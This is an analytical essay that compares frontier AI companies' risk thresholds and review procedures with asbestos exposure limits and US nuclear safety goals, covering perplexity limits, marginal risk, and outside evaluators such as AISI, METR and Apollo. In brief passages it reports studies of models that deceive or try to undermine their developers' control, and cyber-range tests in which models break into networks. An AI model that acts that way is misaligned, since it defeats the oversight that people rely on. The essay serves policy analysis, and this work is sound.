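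Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, set a level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reached if it gave attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. It also set levels for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behavior, and for machine learning research. A model reached the level for automated research if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

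The three companies describe the less advanced weapons threat in similar terms, perhaps because the evidence supports the same conclusion, or perhaps only because they read one another's policies. They agree less about research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress. OpenAI's Critical level required a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Its High level came much earlier, when a model was worth as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. As far as the policies show, nobody has found a point at which faster research becomes dangerous, so each company has picked one. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It had already changed two of its thresholds by the time it published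 its *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that every developer could use. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, which it learns to do in a first stage of training called pretraining. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, the same as for a blind guess among eight options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called the loss.

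*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures and argued that perplexity could help inform shared safety standards. Under these standards, developers would commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had improved their understanding and monitoring of AI behavior by an agreed amount. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

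Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He released Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected to a limit based on loss, arguing that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could game it easily, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward.

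OpenAI's models support the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the published graph as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved over the next three years.

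In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much a limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capabilities at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into the other methods.

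Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example of gaming the limit. A company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass every limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and some changes to training would be hard to classify as gaming at all. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could then catch up very quickly if the limit were lifted or someone broke it. They still favor the proposal, because they think a delay is worth having and developers could improve the standard over time. But they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki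 didn't name one.

### A dose and an ability

Perplexity gives regulators a number, which is also the main attraction of a fibre count. But the Rochdale study, however bad it was, connected fibres in the air to disease in the people breathing them. Nobody has a comparable curve connecting perplexity to harm, and the curve connecting perplexity to ability is poor. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

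The thresholds in the companies' policies are more closely tied to harm, but they still don't measure it directly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. The trial measured how much the model improved a written plan. Calculating the risk of death would also require estimates of how many people would try, how many could carry out the plan, and how many the police or the safeguards would stop. An error in any of those estimates could change the result more than the difference in scores does.

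This is partly because AI developers are setting thresholds before there are victims, and it would be perverse to hold that against them. But it makes their thresholds harder to refute than the 2-fibre limit was. Berry and colleagues could show that the limit was wrong because it came with a predicted rate of disease, whereas a threshold such as "significantly help" comes with no predicted rate of any outcome.

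An exposure limit also restricts the hazard itself. A factory over the limit has to reduce its dust, but it can often keep selling the same product. With AI, the dangerous ability is often part of the product, so most of the companies' thresholds call for safeguards around the ability without restricting it. A binding perplexity limit would instead restrict the models themselves, which may be why its gaps drew such close attention.

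The asbestos industry hid evidence that its product was killing people, and nothing comparable has come to light about how the AI companies chose their thresholds. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. But the British Occupational Hygiene Society was also a third party, and it set an asbestos limit several times too high because it relied on one company's dust measurements and on data about the men still well enough to work there. An outside body for AI would have the same problem unless it could run its own tests and see results the company would rather leave out.

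## How much risk is accepted, in nuclear power and in AI

Like the committee behind the 1968 asbestos limit, American nuclear regulators eventually stated how much risk they would accept. They expressed it as the yearly chance that a plant kills someone living nearby. The leading AI developers describe the catastrophes they want to avoid in some detail, but their published standards don't specify what yearly probability of those catastrophes would be too high.

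### From judgement to a number

American reactor regulation also had no such number for its first twenty years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the term. Engineers picked a set of severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and designed plants to withstand them, with further barriers in case one failed. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that regulators in this period never directly addressed how safe was safe enough, or quantified the risk they were accepting.

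In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested a criterion based on how often an accident happens and how severe it is. Farmer measured severity by the amount of radioactive iodine released. On a graph of frequency against size of release, a downward-sloping line separates acceptable accidents from unacceptable ones, so a small release can be fairly frequent but a large one has to be very rare.

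In a 1969 article, the American engineer Chauncey Starr estimated how much risk the public accepts by comparing the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from things they choose to do, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them. This question became known as "How safe is safe enough?" The method's weakness is that people may live with a hazard because they can't avoid it or don't know about it. The workers at Rochdale, for example, had hardly agreed to theirs. By 1981 Starr was at the Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities fund, and proposed that no person's risk of death from a nuclear plant should exceed 1 in 10,000 a year. Designers would aim for 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone.

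Neither approach was much use until someone could calculate the risk of an actual reactor. The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in October 1975, was the first to do so thoroughly. It started from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 when needed. That sequence would damage the reactor once in 100,000 years. Adding up all such sequences, the study estimated that the core of a given reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years.

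The study's executive summary compared this danger with more familiar ones, and put the risk of mass deaths from 100 reactors near the risk from meteorites. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis found that the method was valuable, but that the study greatly understated its uncertainty and its summary described it poorly. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted. The accident fit a warning in the body of the study that small leaks and human error mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had focused on.

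### Deriving the safety goals

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended that the NRC explain its safety philosophy better. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, drafted trial safety goals in 1980. After two workshops and a two-year trial, the NRC adopted its final goals in August 1986.

It began with two principles. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". The risk to society should also be no greater than, or at least comparable to, that of generating electricity in other ways. The Commission then took 0.1% of the risks people already faced as its measure of an insignificant addition. In the United States the yearly risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, and the risk of dying of cancer about 2 in 1,000:

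5 in 10,000 × 0.1% = 5 in 10 million a year (early death from a reactor accident)

2 in 1,000 × 0.1% = 2 in a million a year (death from cancer caused by the plant)

The first figure applies to an average person within a mile of the site, and the second to people within ten miles. Nobody derived the 0.1% from anything, but the Commission thought it low enough that neighbors would have no special reason to worry. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) notes that the Commission also said a plant exceeding 0.1% would not necessarily impose a significant extra risk.

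A regulator can't measure a risk of 5 in 10 million by counting deaths, and calculating it requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and the way radiation spreads. NRC staff therefore use working limits that concern the plant. Severe damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years per reactor. If it does happen, the containment building should hold at least nine times out of ten. Multiplying these gives a limit on large early releases, which are those that escape before people nearby can evacuate:

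1 in 10,000 × 1 in 10 = 1 in 100,000 a year

Dividing the first health goal (5 in 10 million) by the working limit (1 in 100,000) gives 1 in 20, so a plant at the limit meets the goal as long as a large early release would kill no more than 1 in 20 of the people within a mile. A plant would meet the cancer goal even if every damaged core led to a release, as long as the average person within ten miles had less than a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal cancer from that release.

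The working limits depend on the kind of reactor. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports new reactor designs, traces the assumptions behind these limits to a large water-cooled reactor with a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts. A 5-megawatt microreactor would contain several orders of magnitude less radioactive material, so the same frequency of core damage would endanger far fewer people.

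### The limits and the accident record

Commercial reactors in the United States have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and have had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island. If every reactor's risk had been exactly at the working limit, the expected number of such accidents would be about 0.5, and the chance of at least one would be about 40%. The one accident therefore does not show that the risk was above the limit.

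The worldwide record looks worse. The American limit would allow two damaged cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five, or one in every 4,000 reactor-years, not counting partial meltdowns at some small early plants. But American limits didn't apply to Soviet or Japanese reactors, and one tsunami caused all three Fukushima failures. If we count accidents instead of cores, there were three, which is not surprising when two would be expected at the limit.

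This comparison can test the limit on core damage, but not the health goals. A fleet of 100 reactors at the limit for large early releases would have one such release about every thousand years, so decades without one are little evidence of whether the true rate is at the limit or several times above it. Regulators therefore have to rely on the calculation for the rarest and worst accidents.

The safety goals also cover only health, which leaves out much of the harm a nuclear accident can do. Fukushima caused no known early deaths from radiation, but it forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that contaminated land could do major harm to society, as Chernobyl had shown, but the goals still don't cover it. After Fukushima, the advisory committee favored exploring a change to how the rules treat economic damage, but in 2013 the Commission chose only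 to update its cost-benefit guidance.

### Discipline or reassurance

*Safe Enough?* (2021), by the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock, takes a more favorable view of calculating risk. Officials had hoped the calculations would settle the public argument about reactors. They didn't, but they proved useful for finding weak points in plants. In 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every plant to search for vulnerabilities to severe accidents and, where necessary, to reduce them by changing equipment or procedures. Most owners searched by calculating probabilities, which helps engineers decide what to fix first, such as a pump that accounts for a third of a plant's risk.

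John Downer, a sociologist of technology, is much more critical. *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) examines how experts protected the credibility of risk calculations after the accident. They could argue that other reactors were different, that the operator had broken the rules, or that engineers had since fixed the problem. Any of these may be true in a given case, but if one of these arguments is always available, no accident counts against the method, and governments can keep treating a meltdown as too unlikely to affect policy.

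The NRC's own documents give this reading some support. Its 1986 policy stated that severe accidents "can erode public confidence in the safety of nuclear power" and destabilize the industry, so public acceptance was at least one of its aims. The numbers were also close to what the industry had wanted. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, had proposed the same limit of 1 in 10,000 on serious core damage, reasoning that an accident like Three Mile Island would then recur once in several decades. In 1990 the Commission found that a sample of plants already did better than the health goals required. It noted that this might reflect excessive caution in its existing rules, but whatever the reason, goals that existing plants already meet force few changes.

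A plant that meets the numerical limits may even avoid further safety requirements. When the NRC wants an existing plant to go beyond adequate protection, it must usually show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost, and it uses the core-damage limit to screen such proposals. Reactor makers and utilities later set themselves a target ten times stricter for new designs. The Commission welcomed the target but refused to make it a requirement.

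Yet the goals can't have caused the main American expansion. Utilities placed most of their reactor orders before the Reactor Safety Study came out, and after 1978 they ordered no new reactors for about thirty years. The goals may have helped half-built plants to open and old ones to stay open. But most of the growth took place while regulators offered the public engineering judgement without a numerical risk figure. This counts against the idea that quantifying the risk is what makes expansion acceptable, but it leaves open whether the earlier, vaguer assurances did.

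The Commission gave the goals less power than either reading might suggest. It told its staff to use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, not to decide whether to license a particular plant. In 2024, while drafting a rule for new kinds of reactor, it again declined to write the health goals into law.

### What AI developers offer instead

Anthropic's main standard is the "strong argument". For weapons, the argument has to show that people who use or steal a model won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The table of thresholds doesn't give a probability for "significantly" or a level of confidence that the argument should produce in a reader. Two reviewers could agree that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 and still disagree about whether it passes.

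Anthropic used to describe its policy as a promise to keep risk below "acceptable levels", but version 3.0 removed that language, as Williams and Freund note. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. This resembles how governments approve drugs, except that the chief executive and another company officer normally make the final decision. The policy sets no limit on risk that applies regardless of the benefits.

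OpenAI's framework of April 2025 specified how large a harm had to be to count as severe, and required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 relied on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and left company reviewers to decide whether it was adequate. Both companies specified a severity of harm, the horizontal axis of Farmer's graph, but neither specified an acceptable frequency, the vertical axis.

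xAI came closer to a number in August 2025, when it required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a test. That is a failure rate for a safeguard, like the one-in-ten limit on containment. To turn it into a risk, one would need to know how often dangerous people ask, how many times they can try again, and what they can do with an answer.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, also sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Companies that sign it must define tiers of risk based on model capabilities, to which they may add estimates of risk, and must explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable. Each company chooses its own values for the tiers.

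### Acceptable compared with what?

A developer can also argue that its model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same danger. This marginal risk argument has gradually become more prominent in Anthropic's policy. Williams and Freund trace it to a clause in the first version, which let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar provision.

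Anthropic now treats the argument as an ordinary part of some decisions, with conditions. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies on the argument to go ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who help choose the board. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

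The argument from marginal risk is sometimes right. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and together they create a 1% yearly chance of a biological attack. A terrorist needs only one model, so if one company withdraws, the terrorist uses another and the chance stays at 1%. Each company can truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, and a company that withdrew alone would lose the benefits of its model without making anyone safer.

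But all five companies can make this argument at once, and then nobody is responsible for the 1%. Anthropic's comparison is with risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and the argument depends mostly on the word "unavoidably". A company acting alone can't avoid the risks from its four rivals' models, but a government that can regulate all five could, and so could the companies if they made an agreement. The argument is also much weaker for accidents that each company could cause separately. If each of the five has a 1% yearly chance of losing control of a dangerous system, and the chances are independent, the yearly chance that at least one does is about 4.9%, and each company adds nearly a full percentage point.

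Nuclear regulators also compared the risks of reactors with those of competing ways to generate electricity. In 1980 the NRC's advisers cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. They proposed that a nuclear plant should cause fewer than two cancer deaths for the same output, with ten as the absolute limit. A new reactor could replace a coal plant and remove the danger it was compared with, whereas a new AI model usually joins its rivals without replacing them. The NRC also set separate health goals for reactors, which applied however dangerous the competing coal plants were.

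Williams and Freund think the collective problem behind Anthropic's change is real, and they prefer an open exception to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also recognize that the old arrangement encouraged the company to argue that a marginal increase was small even when it wasn't. Requiring board approval leaves that incentive in place, but more people have to endorse the argument.

### Proposals to set a number

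In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that companies state how much risk would be too much. For instance, a threshold might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. The NRC uses its safety goals in a similar way, to check its rules rather than to test each plant. They also thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set the risk thresholds.

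Some researchers have since tried to produce the estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues split cyberattacks into steps, much as the Reactor Safety Study split accidents. Experts estimated how a model with a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A simulation then combined their estimates and carried the uncertainty through to the result.

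The obvious objection is that such estimates are too uncertain to base a decision on, and experience with nuclear power supports this objection. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry's risk studies, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same owner and the same design. The original calculations showed an accident to be about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, but some recalculation reduced this to only twice as likely. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in another type of reactor had been much less reliable in practice than estimated. If engineers' estimates can be this wrong for pumps and valves, estimates of what terrorists or misaligned AI systems will do could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

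On the other hand, critics could spot the discrepancy in Tennessee because they had two numbers to compare. A strong argument in words may rest on an equally bad guess, and readers would find it harder to notice. The NRC's advisers conceded in 1987 that analysts could not calculate risk precisely, but still expected better and more consistent decisions with the goals than without them.

### Applying the nuclear goal to everyone

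Suppose a regulator held AI to the nuclear goal for early deaths, and applied it to all 8 billion people:

5 in 10 million × 8 billion people = 4,000 expected deaths a year

If the only danger were a single event that kills a billion people, its yearly probability would have to stay below:

4,000 ÷ 1 billion = 4 in a million

That is once in 250,000 years. For an event that kills everyone, the limit would be 5 in 10 million a year, or once in 2 million years. Christiano's hypothetical 1% risk of extinction, if spread evenly over ten years, would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 2,000 times that limit.

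The nuclear goal limits risk to the average person within a mile of a plant, and was never meant for risks to the whole world. People farther from the plant bear much less risk. If 1,000 people live within that mile, a plant exactly at the goal causes an expected 0.0005 early deaths a year among them. The same personal risk applied to everyone in the world would cause 8 million times as many. A regulator might reasonably accept that level of risk for a plant's neighbors but refuse it for the whole world.

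Reactors in different places also mostly threaten different people, whereas every frontier AI model could threaten the same 8 billion people. A risk goal for the whole industry would have to be divided among the developers, and a company that relied on the marginal risk argument would be accepting responsibility for almost none of the total risk.

An average also counts one event that kills a billion people as no worse than a million separate accidents that kill a thousand each. The NRC's advisers wanted to give slightly more weight to accidents with many early deaths, but the 1986 health goals do not do this. The case for extra weight is much stronger for AI, because the worst outcome might leave nobody to recover, and adding that weight would make the limit even stricter.

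The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks, and it relied on other rules to keep them low. Preventing deliberate misuse is central to AI companies' policies, so a goal with the same exclusion would leave out much of what those policies cover.

A numerical limit could still be useful for AI, although these differences rule out copying the one used for nuclear power. A regulator needs less precision the further the estimate is from the limit. If a company's best estimate were 3 in a million a year against a limit of 4 in a million, the uncertainty would make the comparison meaningless. If the estimate were 1 in 1,000, the true risk would exceed the limit even if the estimate were a hundred times too high.

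## Who measures the risk, and who checks

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a civilian nuclear industry while also judging its risks and protecting the public from them. In 1961 the AEC gave its regulatory staff a separate reporting line to the commissioners, but the commissioners remained responsible for both jobs until 1974.

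The conflict affected what the public learned. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that a very bad reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. When the laboratory updated the study for larger reactors in the mid-1960s, the worst estimate rose to about 45,000. The AEC withheld the update until 1973, when critics demanded it under freedom-of-information law. In small-scale tests of emergency cooling in Idaho around 1970, the water failed to reach the model core. At hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the agency's emergency cooling rules. The division that paid for their safety research was also developing a new type of reactor, and its director cared more about that project.

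Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in October 1974. It moved research and promotion to a new energy agency, and licensing and inspection to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no reactor program of its own to protect. But most of the NRC's staff and rules came from the AEC, and in 1979 the presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC.

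Utilities ordered most of their reactors while the AEC was both promoting and regulating nuclear power, which fits the legitimation charge. But by the early 1970s, this dual role had become one of the main reasons people gave for distrusting the agency. An organization that vouches for the safety of its own project may reassure people only temporarily.

### What a resident inspector can do

In the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, and after Three Mile Island it extended the practice to every site. Most sites now have at least two. The inspectors work for the NRC, which collects fees from the plants by law, and they must leave a site after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

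The NRC's rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors an office and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. An inspector can walk into the control room at night, watch a pump test, read the plant's internal log of faults and talk to anyone who works there.

Inspectors report problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine the owner or suspend its license. They can't operate the reactor, and they don't shut it down on their own authority. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

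Resident inspection can also fail. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had been on site during the corrosion. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, then let the owner wait until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced that decision.

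### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. They ask colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, for criticism. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only when a marginal risk argument plays a major part in it.

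Anthropic releases most models without waiting for one of these reports. If a model released between reports is significantly more capable, the company promises a separate analysis of the risks.

Outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory whenever the trust asks for it. It is also mandatory when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the redactions are that serious. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and trust receiving it, and has 30 days to comment. The chief executive has therefore approved the report before the mandatory review begins, except in the marginal-risk cases. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier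 but hasn't promised to.

The company's own judgement therefore matters a great deal. Early in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. Under that judgement, outside review of a report on the model would be optional unless the trust requested it.

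As further protections, the policy shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches anonymously, and has an outside party check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. That check doesn't cover whether the company reached the right conclusions.

### Inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI's own leaders reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. OpenAI says the group assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The committee can also delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025). The 2025 framework provided for outside evaluation only if the company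 thought a deployment needed deeper testing and an evaluator was available.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 followed this pattern. After confirming the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity, OpenAI measured its own safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, an outside security firm, separately tested the model's ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63%, 30% and 39% on easy, medium and hard challenges, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the very hardest challenges. Irregular could confirm that the danger had grown, but OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were good enough to release the model.

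It is not entirely clear who inside OpenAI now does this work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that in both accounts, senior people in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks. The accounts differ on whether a preparedness team still exists. If it doesn't, the Safety Advisory Group may be the first to consider all of a model's risks together.

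Google DeepMind has published less about its procedure. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, company councils would review and approve the response when a model reached a warning level. Later that year, the company gave the British government's AI Security Institute and private evaluators early access to Gemini 3. As with OpenAI, company officials made the final decision.

All three companies therefore have an arrangement similar to the AEC's after 1961, in which specialists assess the risk and report to people who also have to make the product succeed.

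### The AI Security Institute's test

The most independent check on the Astra rating came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and measures how far models get in attacking them. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an earlier network that took 32 steps to defeat, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built a harder network with no deliberately planted way in.

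In December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into the new network without help in every run they completed, and both did original security research to get in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for the two Astra models.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to real, well-defended systems, so the result strongly supports the rating but doesn't quite prove it.

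AISI also published its findings three months after OpenAI announced the model, and it confirmed a rating that committed OpenAI to more precautions. A company has little reason to overstate its own model's risk. An outside checker faces a harder test when a company rates a model as safe and the checker disagrees.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's early work with AI companies was informal, and METR described it as a set of pilots. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research, where Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence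 that had appeared since, including its own tests.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August report in the autumn, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it did not exercise that right and made no redactions.

A second team, from METR, had much more access when it looked at automated research again. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, the speed-up that defines its threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a less certain picture, with a central estimate just under two and aanything above two described as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators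 implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

No outsider could have learned this from the public report, so the review is good evidence that access is worth having. It also shows how little that access helps everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Cotra's summary of the published findings, Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past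 year as over the year before, and AI was probably the main reason they were still improving at that pace. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the second finding. Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the project, and so had only the public version to judge from.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to bad behavior, which evaluators can't learn by testing the model alone.

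Anthropic's version began in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. METR sent six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station inside large banks. Under the terms that Sizov (2026) quotes on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are less restrictive than those for the November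 assessment, under which Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's agreements with four organizations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception. METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning training run, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mostly to help OpenAI's researchers.

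Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

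Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but argued that the arrangement fell short of what Sam Altman had promised. That seems fair, since a resident inspector who needed the plant's permission to quote an operator would learn much less from operators.

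### Grading the frameworks from outside

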